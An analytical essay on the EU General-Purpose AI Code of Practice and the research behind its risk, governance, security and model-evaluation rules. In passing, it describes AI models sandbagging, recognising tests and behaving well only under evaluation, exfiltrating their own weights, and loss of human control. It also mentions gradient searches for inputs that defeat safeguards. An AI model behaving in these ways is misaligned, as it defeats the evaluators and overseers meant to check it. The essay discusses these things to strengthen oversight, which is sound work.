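Companies had already promised in Seoul to stop in extreme cases. The Code extends that promise to any systemic risk that a signatory finds unacceptable, and the signatory has to show a regulator why it went ahead. Signatories normally give the AI Office the Model Report by the day the model enters the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A company may submit the report up to 15 business days late, but only if it has supplied an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

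The Code also makes it harder for a company to abandon its framework quietly. At least once a year after release, a signatory must check whether its framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it. The company can still change the framework, including by relaxing a threshold, but it must log what it changed and send the AI Office the new version along with the reasons for the change.

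Each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Under Measure 3.4, it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it may express the result as a word, such as "moderate". Our fictional company's 95% standard for its filters would satisfy Campos and colleagues only if the company had derived it from a stated limit on the chance of an attack. Under the Code, the company could defend the figure with a general argument that few attackers would persist after so many failures.

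The final Code would have been better if it had kept the second draft's sentence requiring a comparable scale, which applied only "where possible". There are decent reasons for leaving the number out, but they count against a precise figure more than against a comparable scale. Nobody can yet calculate the yearly probability of an AI-assisted biological attack with anything like an aircraft engineer's confidence, and false precision might protect companies more than the public. The AI Act doesn't set a number either, so critics could have accused the drafters of legislating if they had set one.

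### Who inside the company is responsible

A threshold is of little use if the person who applies it also wants to launch the product. Jonas Schuett, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, addressed this problem in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), before any of the scaling policies existed. He applied to AI companies a model that banks and many other listed companies use. The first line is the managers who build the products and handle their risks. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports directly to the board.

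Measure 8.1 of the Code divides responsibility into four parts:

- Oversight belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks belongs to executives who run research or products.
- Support and monitoring belong to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit.

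The last three correspond to Schuett's three lines, and the first to the board above them. Schuett also described a "cascading responsibility structure" among operational managers, and the Code's paragraph on ownership uses the same phrase. He thanked Markus Anderljung, who later became one of the Code's vice-chairs. The shared wording makes this a credible link, the third-best grade, but doesn't prove it, because Schuett took the model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, whose publications the drafters could have used directly.

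Measure 8.1 lets companies arrange these responsibilities to suit their structure, but a company that adopts the arrangement above, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to comply. This gives considerable weight to how a company is organised. Schuett found no good studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although 75% of respondents in a 2015 survey of internal auditors said their organisations followed it. Critics point out that risk staff may see only what product managers choose to show them, and that several layers of control can create a false sense of security. Schuett still thought the model likely to expose some gaps, and considered internal audit especially valuable to part-time board members, who otherwise depend on executives for information.

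### Security against ten professionals

The company policies required stronger security for more dangerous models, but outsiders had no common way to judge how strong a company's security was. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provided one. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. It sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, asked the experts which attacks each category could carry out, and defined five matching security levels. A protective measure belongs to the lowest level at which the attack it prevents becomes feasible.

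The Code's first draft set no required security level, and its drafters sought comments on which cybersecurity standards should apply at which tier, according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). In the second draft, Oliver and colleagues chose RAND's third security level, which covers attacks by well-resourced criminals and malicious insiders. They encouraged companies that expected attacks by states to aim for the fourth level or higher.

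The final Code instead describes the attacker. Under Commitment 6, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that must cover insiders and outside attackers who are not working for a state. The glossary defines these outsiders as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company. This definition matches RAND's third category of attacker almost word for word, with euros in place of dollars.

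Samwald and colleagues name the RAND report once, in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance that a company can compare its security against in the Model Report. The citation and the borrowed definition clearly show RAND's influence. Signatories must withstand the attacker that RAND described, using the measures in Appendix 4 or others that achieve the same objectives, but they don't have to reach a RAND security level.

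Appendix 4 is the most concrete part of the safety chapter. Companies must keep a register of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, check who needs access at least every six months, and run background checks on staff who could read or alter them. To guard against the model itself, companies must also isolate it so that it cannot copy its own weights out, and look for signs that someone has tampered with its training data. The second draft's list included neither of these last two measures.

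The second draft also covered unreleased "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make a model better or cheaper to train, but the final appendix omits them. A later RAND report suggests a practical reason. Insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so they are harder to lock away than weights, which sit in files. The omission still matters because a rival who learns the techniques may be able to train a similar model without stealing anything else.

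Commitment 6 ends once a company makes the weights publicly available, and it exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. Both limits follow from its purpose. Its treatment of states is more debatable, because a company must consider "other expected threat actors" but decides for itself whether a foreign intelligence service is one of them. RAND found eight attack methods that are probably feasible only for the two most capable categories of attacker, so a company could meet the Code's minimum and have no defence against these methods.

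### Research ideas that became optional

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "appropriate" and can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. It lists eight optional examples. Most are familiar, such as cleaning the training data or limiting access to vetted users. The sixth is "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which no company could apply to a large language model when the Code appeared.

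In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed safety guarantees for AI in the paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A developer would need a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, a precise statement of which outcomes are safe, and a verifier that proves the AI will stay within them, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't. An engineer can offer something similar for a bridge, because the loads and materials are well understood. The paper's link to the Code is Bengio, who later chaired the Code's working group on risk mitigation.

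His position did not make the idea mandatory. The second draft only encouraged companies to consider it, and the final Code lists it beside other emerging techniques, such as protocols for AI agents to identify themselves and communicate safely. Campos and colleagues, who also wanted positive proof of safety for dangerous models, acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that gave strong guarantees for large language models. The drafters could hardly have required such a guarantee, since that would have amounted to a ban. But the drafters could have asked companies to report on their progress towards one, as Campos and colleagues proposed when they called for "credible plans" to develop such methods.

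### Is the standard circular?

A critic could object that the companies set the standard by which officials judge them, because the glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. Under that definition, weak filters would count as best practice if all the providers accepted them.

The glossary separately defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Under this definition, a company can't defend a method merely by showing that its competitors use it. How far the objection succeeds therefore depends on which standard applies to each duty.

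The Code requires frameworks, model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates to be at least state of the art. Safeguards need only be "appropriate", a standard that companies can meet through best practice, according to the glossary. The second draft had required state-of-the-art safeguards. The drafters lowered that standard but kept the higher one for assessing risk, probably because the newest safeguard isn't always the most reliable.

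Even for safeguards, the companies' own practice does not fully determine the standard they must meet. An appropriate measure must also be suitable for reducing the risk, whatever the industry thinks of it, and according to a recital, companies will often need to use the state of the art. If testers repeatedly defeat a filter that every company uses, the AI Office can reject it under the wording of Measure 5.1.

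A harder problem is that the companies also do much of the leading research. They have the largest models and the most computing power, and they can keep useful methods secret. When an official asks whether a better technique exists, the people who know may all work for signatories. Measure 10.1 helps a little, because a company must be able to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks. Independent researchers can help more by publishing methods that officials can compare with the companies' own.

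### Legal endogeneity

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how organisations shape the laws that are supposed to control them. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which spread from one employer to the next. In time, judges began to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called the process "legal endogeneity", because the meaning of the law came from the organisations it regulated.

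The early stages of her account fit the Code well. Article 55 is broad, and the companies' approach to managing severe risks became the first commitment in the safety chapter. The order differs, since Anthropic and OpenAI published their policies before the Act was final. But the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, and companies knew some regulation was coming.

The forms are also spreading, as Edelman's theory predicts. In November 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, updated a template that any developer can copy to write a framework (METR 2025). The template draws mainly on the Code and also on the common elements of company policies, so companies can now reuse text that began in companies and passed through the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the safety chapter might influence norms for advanced AI worldwide.

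Measure 8.1 comes closest to the outcome that worried Edelman. A company that appoints the right committee and officers is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly, although nobody has shown that this structure makes AI safer. A chief risk officer whom the chief executive routinely overrules would still count as one of those officers.

Other parts of the Code fit the theory less well. Companies did not invent the attacker described in Commitment 6, although their staff advised RAND, and Measure 4.2 turned a promise companies could withdraw into a condition for every release. The Code also requires companies to report how their safeguards performed, and outside testers normally take part in the evaluations. By contrast, the employers Edelman studied rarely had to prove that a grievance procedure reduced discrimination.

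Whether the Code reaches deference, the last stage in Edelman's theory, depends on how officials use these powers. METR says it doesn't believe its own template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore fill in every section and produce a framework that looks complete but may not reduce risks enough. If the AI Office accepts such a framework because it has the right headings, it will be deferring in the way Edelman described in American employment law.

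## The Code's testing rules and the research on model evaluation

Risk tiers restrain a company only if someone correctly measures whether its model has reached them. The Code's safety chapter supplies the testing methods that Article 55 of the AI Act leaves open, in Measure 3.2 (testing a model), Measure 3.5 (monitoring it after release) and a long appendix on evaluations. Four papers from 2023 and 2024 had already proposed much of this material. Samwald and colleagues cite no research in these passages, so the case that the papers influenced the Code depends on shared authors and matching wording.

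### What the tests must find out

In 2023 researchers routinely tested language models for truthfulness, toxic language and social bias, but rarely for abilities that could cause a catastrophe. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed two kinds of test for these. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can do something very harmful, such as break into computer networks or help build a weapon. Alignment evaluations test whether it tends to use such abilities harmfully. Shevlane and colleagues wanted testers to use careful prompting and extra training to bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show, and to study its internal workings as well as its answers. They wrote that testers would eventually need methods that could rule out a model deliberately appearing safe to pass.

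Measure 3.2 has the same two parts. Signatories must test a model's capabilities and its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, using methods that are at least state of the art. They must also do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, and eight of them appear in the Code's list of capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk. The ninth, political strategy, is covered at most by the word "strategising".

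Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung were among the paper's 21 authors, and both later helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter. Their involvement in both, along with the overlap between the lists, suggests that the paper influenced the chapter. But other authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the same ideas could have reached the drafters through those companies.

The Code is more specific than the paper about the quality of the tests. Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

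- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test as the evaluators ran it.
- External validity means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A company might test its model's hacking ability on twelve puzzles whose solutions are on the internet. This test would have poor internal validity, because the model may have memorised the solutions and twelve puzzles are a small sample. It would also have poor external validity if the puzzles, unlike real networks, have no staff who notice intruders.

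Even a well-designed test can underestimate what a model can do if the testers don't try hard enough. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must therefore match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and give the model the tools it will have in real products. They must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could.

In the second draft, Oliver and colleagues proposed two targets for measuring this effort. For the highest risk tiers, the engineering hours a company spent bringing out a model's abilities would average 75% of the hours spent on its largest project unrelated to safety. Other people would also have reproduced half of the evaluations used as evidence for the highest tier. The drafters dropped both targets along with all the others. These two would have been useful because an official can check hours and reproductions against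 records, whereas a company can defend almost any serious effort as state of the art.

The full standard applies when a company assesses a model before release, and again when a major change undermines that assessment. In between, the company can rely on quick, automated tests that don't have to meet the standard.

### How far testers can see into a model

Outside testers of closed models could mostly only send questions and read the answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that this "black-box" access was not enough for a rigorous audit and that auditors should have two other kinds as well. "White-box" access covers the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients, which show how small changes to an input or a weight would change the output. It also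 allows fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data, documentation, and the results of the company's own tests.

White-box access allows tests that are impossible from outside. An auditor can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that defeat a safeguard, including strings of apparent nonsense that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to find out whether it still has a harmful ability that the developer trained it not to show.

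Auditors who can examine a model's activations can also draw conclusions that they couldn't support by questioning the model alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this. White-box access lets the auditor check whether the user's politics can be read from the model's activations. If they can't, the auditor has much better evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

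*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and notes that it shows how the system would behave in practice, allows the same methods to be used on any model, and reduces the company's risk of a leak. Google had gone further in 2021, when it lobbied EU legislators on the AI Act. According to Casper and colleagues, it argued that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

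The final Code is closer to the position of Casper and colleagues. Appendix 3.4 requires companies to give evaluation teams, "as appropriate", access to the model's activations, gradients, raw outputs and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Teams must also be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards, and receive relevant training data and past test results. The words "as appropriate" leave companies considerable room to provide less, and companies may take into account the security risks of deeper access.

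None of the Code's chairs or vice-chairs co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues, but the Code's second draft shares some of the paper's wording. The draft committed companies to work towards giving more evaluators "grey- and white-box access", where grey-box means a partial view of a model's workings. The shared wording is fairly weak evidence that the draft drew on the paper, because software testers had used both terms before AI researchers adopted them.

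Evaluators need time as well as access. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) sets out six requirements for outside scrutiny (ASPIRE): access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. It recommends at least six months of outside scrutiny or adversarial testing before the release of a leading model, about as long as OpenAI had spent evaluating GPT-4. The Code's Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, less than a sixth as long. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the Code's figure is a minimum for evaluating a particular risk, while the paper's covers all outside scrutiny of a model.

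This is another case of shared authorship, because Anderljung was a vice-chair. The link is closer than the final text suggests, because the second draft put outside assessment in the part on governance, which his working group was responsible for. The final Code also requires adequate computing power and staff, as the paper did.

The meaning of "adequate" access is still unsettled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that companies and evaluators report access inconsistently. The paper proposes standard access levels that correspond to the Code's requirements. These levels are based on how much of the model evaluators can use, what they learn about it, and how long they have. The levels rely on public information, so they may not match what companies provide.

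### Protection for testers after release

A researcher who tries to make a commercial model produce dangerous instructions may be breaking the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies make two voluntary promises to people who test models in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they followed established practice for disclosing security flaws, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. Under the proposal, a company could not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.

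Measure 3.5 contains a version of both promises. After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing the results. This wording matches the two safe harbours, and the second draft used the term "safe harbour". Rishi Bommasani, one of Longpre's co-authors, was later vice-chair for transparency, but he worked on a different chapter of the Code. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended safe harbours in 2023, so the drafters may have taken the idea from either paper.

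The final Code replaces the good-faith test with five conditions. Evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's published disclosure procedure. These conditions are harder for a company to use against a researcher who has merely embarrassed it. The company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, about six weeks, unless the circumstances are exceptional, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. The second draft allowed 60 days. It also set a target, omitted from the final text, of giving evaluators access within 30 days of a request.

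The protection is narrower than Longpre and colleagues wanted. Each company publishes its own selection criteria and decides how many evaluators to admit, so a researcher with an ordinary account is probably not covered. The promise also binds only the signatory, so it gives a tester no immunity from other companies or prosecutors.

Terms of service are still an obstacle to testing for people outside these programmes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Six had terms that either restrict performance testing or ban certain competitive uses in ways that may discourage testing.

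### The dispute over outside evaluation before release

Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that policymakers make external audits mandatory for highly capable models. Several of these researchers worked for leading AI companies, but the companies objected when the Code's drafters proposed something similar.

Oliver and colleagues summarised the objections to the first draft. Providers said that there were too few established evaluators, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might become a system of approval before release. Other participants wanted stricter requirements.

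As a compromise, the second draft required a provider to use outside assessors for a particular risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. To address fears of prior approval, the drafters made the outside assessment due only at release, as part of the Model Report. A provider could reject the assessors' conclusions if it recorded its disagreement.

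The third draft made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed these changes but thought that the draft as a whole had "considerably diluted" the safeguards. Slaughter and May reported that industry groups called the external assessments "burdensome".

In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) defended the requirement nine days after the third draft appeared. They compared a provider that relies only on its own tests to a student who writes and grades their own exam. They pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers, as well as yearly audits of the largest online platforms. They also argued that outside evaluation would help small European companies, which build products on large models but lack the bargaining power to demand evidence of safety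 from the developers.

The comparison with boilers is more useful for showing why inspectors should be independent than for showing how they should test. A boiler inspector can test against settled engineering standards, while model evaluators are still working out which tests to trust. This uncertainty also gives a company more freedom to choose a test that its model will pass, which strengthens the case for involving an outsider.

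Soder and Oueslati wanted outside assessment by default, with one exception for providers that found no qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final Code has the same default and exception, and one example it gives of a search is a public call open for 20 business days, or four weeks. A connection is plausible because Lisa Soder had co-written the ASPIRE paper with Anderljung. But four weeks is an ordinary length for a public call, so the match is only modest evidence that Soder and Oueslati's statement influenced the Code.

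The final Code also narrowed the role of outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 requires them to test the model, but they don't have to review the company's estimate of the risk or its decision to release. This answers much of Martin Ebers's objection that the third draft went beyond Article 55, but a company can now interpret the evaluators' test results without having anyone else check its conclusions.

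### Two ways to release a model without outside evaluators

A signatory can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, called the safe reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have gone through the full assessment with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model well, which is presumed if the signatory developed it, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

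The new model then has to meet three conditions. It must not create any materially different way for the harm to occur. Its scores on relevant short benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no known difference from the reference model, such as weaker filters, that would materially increase the risk.

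A fictional company released Model A after outside evaluators had tested it for biological and hacking risks. Six months later it wants to sell Model B, a cheaper version with the same filters. Model B scores lower than Model A on a short biology benchmark (61% versus 68%) but higher on a hacking benchmark (63% versus 55%). If the other conditions hold, the company can skip outside evaluation for biological weapons but must still arrange it for cyberattacks. It must explain the biological exemption in the Model Report.

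If someone then finds an easy way to extract weapons advice from Model A, it stops being a safe reference model. The company has six months to find another safe reference model or complete the work it skipped on Model B, including the outside test. Other measures could force the company to act sooner if it had reason to think Model B had the same flaw.

This exemption saves effort when a company releases a minor variant of a model. But a model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it, so a company could release a similar model years later without an independent test of either one.

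The other exemption is for companies that search for a qualified evaluator but fail to appoint one. They must start the search early, for instance with the four-week public call, and promptly notify any evaluators they identify. If the search fails, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A second fictional company is about to release a model that is clearly more capable than its last one, so it can't use the first exception. Three months before release, it spends 20 business days advertising for evaluators to test the model for harmful manipulation. Three groups apply. One depends on the company for most of its income, another has no procedures for protecting confidential information, and the third has never tested a model. The company can reject all three and rely on its own tests.

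The company must then adjust for having no outside evaluators. Its next risk tier begins at 50 points on a persuasion test, and it normally treats a tier as reached at 80% of the threshold, or 40 points. Without outside evaluators, it lowers this to 70%, or 35 points. The model scores 37, so the company has to add that tier's safeguards, which it would not have needed at the usual 80%. But the Code doesn't set the size of the adjustment. If the company had lowered the percentage only to 78%, or 39 points, it could have released the model without those safeguards.

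In the Model Report, the company must justify using this exemption. An official who reads the report and thinks the company did not search hard enough can object, but by then the model may already be on sale.

### Who chooses the evaluator

Anderljung and colleagues thought outside scrutiny would be independent only if developers gave up some control over four decisions. They cited Enron, whose auditors failed to report fraud partly because they were not independent of its managers. The table compares their concerns with the final rules for evaluation before release.

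| Decision | Concern of Anderljung and colleagues | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and payment | A developer can press evaluators for friendly treatment | The provider selects them and explains its choice in the Model Report; evaluators may not depend on it financially |
| Scope and methods | A developer can put important questions off-limits | Evaluators cover each systemic risk unless an exit applies, but no rule settles who picks the tests |
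| Access | Whoever grants access can veto the work | The provider grants access, which must be "adequate" |
| Use of the results | A developer can stop evaluators from informing others | Evaluators keep control over publication, within confidentiality agreements |

The Code's rules are strongest on publication and weakest on payment. It forbids financial dependence but doesn't define it, and nobody other than the provider has a duty to pay. An evaluator with many clients can afford to lose one by reporting bad results, but a small organisation that earns half its income from a single developer may not be able to.

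Accreditation would have helped, because an official body would have decided which evaluators were competent and independent. Anderljung and colleagues recommended accrediting or vetting evaluators, and Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme. The Code's second draft included a similar option, under which the AI Office could recognise assessors and a company that used one would not have had to justify its choice. The Office could also have carried out the assessment itself. The final Code contains neither option, although the Act separately gives the Commission power to test models.

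Defenders of the final text can fairly reply that the evaluation field was too small and too young for stricter rules. Shevlane and colleagues called the field under-developed in 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues noted that only a few government bodies may have the expertise needed to test for biological weapons risks. If the Code had allowed only accredited evaluators, a handful of organisations could have delayed every release in Europe, and officials would have had to accredit them before anyone agreed on what a good test was.

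This is a good argument for the search exit but a poor one for removing official recognition. Recognition was optional under the second draft, and any assessor who met the published criteria could do the work, so a short list of recognised evaluators would not have delayed anyone. It would also have given companies and new evaluators a clearer idea of the standard to meet. Soder and Oueslati also expected a firm requirement to attract new evaluators into the market, gradually reducing the shortage.

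### Whether current evaluations meet the standard

Research published since the Code suggests that its standard of rigour is becoming harder to meet. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. It also reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

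A model that recognises a test mainly threatens external validity. If it behaves well only when it detects an evaluation, evaluators will draw the wrong conclusion about how it behaves with real users, even from a large and carefully repeated test. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques to counter this.

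A company can use the best technique available and still not know whether it worked, so the safety margin becomes the main protection. Test recognition also makes the access rules in Appendix 3.4 more important. One reason Shevlane and colleagues gave for not relying on behaviour alone is that a model might behave well only under evaluation, and evaluators who see only a model's answers have little other evidence.

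A sound test can also lose external validity if the company later changes the product. It can retrain the model, adjust its filters, rewrite its standing instructions or send some questions to a different model, all under the same product name. Abraham and Bucknall call such changes "silent updates" when they materially affect what users see and the company doesn't disclose them.

One researcher used public information to score nine companies out of 37 on how well outsiders can follow changes to their models after release, and a co-author checked the evidence. The average score was 16.4, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Seven companies published numerical results from safety tests, and all nine gave their models dated or numbered versions. But none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering a customer's question was the one described in the company's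 safety documents.

The AI Office can learn which versions of a model are on the market, because companies must describe them in their Model Reports. Under Measure 7.6, a company must also complete a new assessment before it releases a deliberate change that materially undermines its case for the model's safety. An independent evaluator trying to repeat a published test doesn't have this information and may unknowingly test a different system.

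The company initially decides whether a change is material. Abraham and Bucknall would replace that judgement with three triggers for disclosure or new tests: a change in what the model can do, a measurable shift in its behaviour, or a change to a component such as a filter. The third trigger would cover many updates that companies now make without telling anyone, but it could also require a notice for every minor repair.

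## Which risks became mandatory and which became optional

The Code's risk tiers, model evaluations and outside evaluators apply only to risks that a signatory has identified as systemic. A signatory doesn't have to test for a risk it leaves off its list. The drafters therefore had to decide which risks every signatory must include, and they changed the rules on this in every version.

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues name four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must identify any other systemic risks themselves, starting from five broad types: risks to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security and society as a whole.

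### The list in four versions

In the table, "mandatory" means that every signatory had to treat the risk as systemic.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
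| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory, as a separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | For "potential consideration" | Company must consider it, then decides |
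| Privacy | Company may add it | Company must consider it | For "potential consideration" | Company must consider it, then decides |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Company must consider them | For "potential consideration" | Company must consider them, then decides |
| Harm to the environment | Company may add it | Company must consider it | For "potential consideration" | Company must consider it, then decides |
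| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Company must consider it, then decides |

Discrimination is the only risk that moved from the mandatory list to the optional one. Automated AI research no longer has its own entry, but it remains mandatory as part of another.

The AI Office had doubts about putting the list in the Code. In a note printed in the second draft by Oliver and colleagues, it pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code, so the list might fit better in official guidelines. The list stayed in the Code, and there is no equivalent list for providers that don't sign.

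### The dispute over discrimination

The second draft's entry on discrimination covered a model's own tendencies and excluded deliberate misuse. One example was the widespread use of models in important automated decisions, where a single bias could affect many people.

Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for this entry to be moved to the optional risks. They made the request in confidential papers they sent to member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory has seen. The chairs and vice-chairs met government representatives during the drafting, so the request could have reached them that way, but nobody has published a record showing that it did. The chairs and vice-chairs also received 336 responses to the second draft, and other respondents may have asked for the same change.

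The third draft shortened the list of mandatory risks. The chairs and vice-chairs, including Oliver and Bommasani, explained that they had kept only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They called some of the removed risks serious, but thought that other laws dealt with them better, including the EU's data protection and online platform laws and the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems.

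A company that sells software for screening job applicants already has duties under the high-risk rules, but it usually can't retrain the model underneath its product. If that model is biased, every product built on it may have the same problem.

Critics say some risks became optional, which is slightly too strong. The third draft required signatories to select a further risk if they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it and if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But each company applied both tests itself. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 asked Corporate Europe Observatory what "foreseeable" meant, and expected providers to decide.

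Two weeks after the draft appeared, the members of the European Parliament and the minister who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology (Bertuzzi, 2025). Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary" and said "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the deal reached in December 2023. They also complained that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" (ANSA, 2025). One of the critics, the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak, called the new conditions a "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria" (Dutch News, *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*, 2025).

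Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the children's rights group 5Rights and the Ada Lovelace Institute, followed with their own letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning*. They pointed out that, under the change, outside evaluators would test only for risks the provider had selected, so a company that left out discrimination would also avoid an independent test for it. Providers could also refuse to give their business customers information about unselected risks.

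### What the final text restored

The final Code removed the label "potential consideration" and made the search for further risks compulsory. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must list the potentially systemic risks that its model could pose. It must draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

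Discrimination can still be excluded at the last step. Appendix 1.2 takes three essential characteristics of a systemic risk from the Act's definition. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

Suppose a company's new model favours male applicants when it ranks CVs, and 3,000 employers use recruitment software built on it. The company has to put discrimination on its initial list. It could then take discrimination off the list by arguing that much simpler software has shown the same bias for years, so the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. An official could answer that employers let this model run the whole selection without supervision only because it is so capable, which makes discrimination on this scale a new risk. Both arguments are reasonable, and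 the Code doesn't settle which is right.

If a company identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it must write scenarios for how the harm could happen, test the model, and decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it must normally bring in outside evaluators. If it doesn't, it only has to describe its identification process in the Model Report. Companies don't have this choice for the four specified risks, which they must treat as systemic.

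Some changes after March favoured the critics. The final list of dangerous capabilities adds a fourteenth entry to the third draft's 13, for capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The final text also gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with human values. The entry on harmful manipulation refers to democratic processes and to exploiting people because of protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin, but it does not cover biased decisions.

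The AI Office can also strengthen the process without amending the Code. When compiling their lists, signatories must take into account relevant information from the Office and the Commission's scientific panel. If the Office announced that it considers large-scale hiring bias a systemic risk, signatories would struggle to justify leaving it off their lists.

Bertuzzi reported that on 9 July 2025, the day before publication, a cross-party group of lawmakers protested against the late "weakening of risk assessment and mitigation provisions". Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, then told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that providers had "obtained important concessions". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, acknowledged that Measure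 2.1 can bring fundamental rights back into the assessment but still called their absence from the specified risks a significant gap.

### Why loss of control stayed

Researchers had documented discrimination by language models well before the drafters downgraded it. They disagreed far more about loss of control, which the final Code defines as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The first full *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, found that some experts considered loss of control implausible and others likely. It also reported broad agreement that models at the time were not capable enough to cause it.

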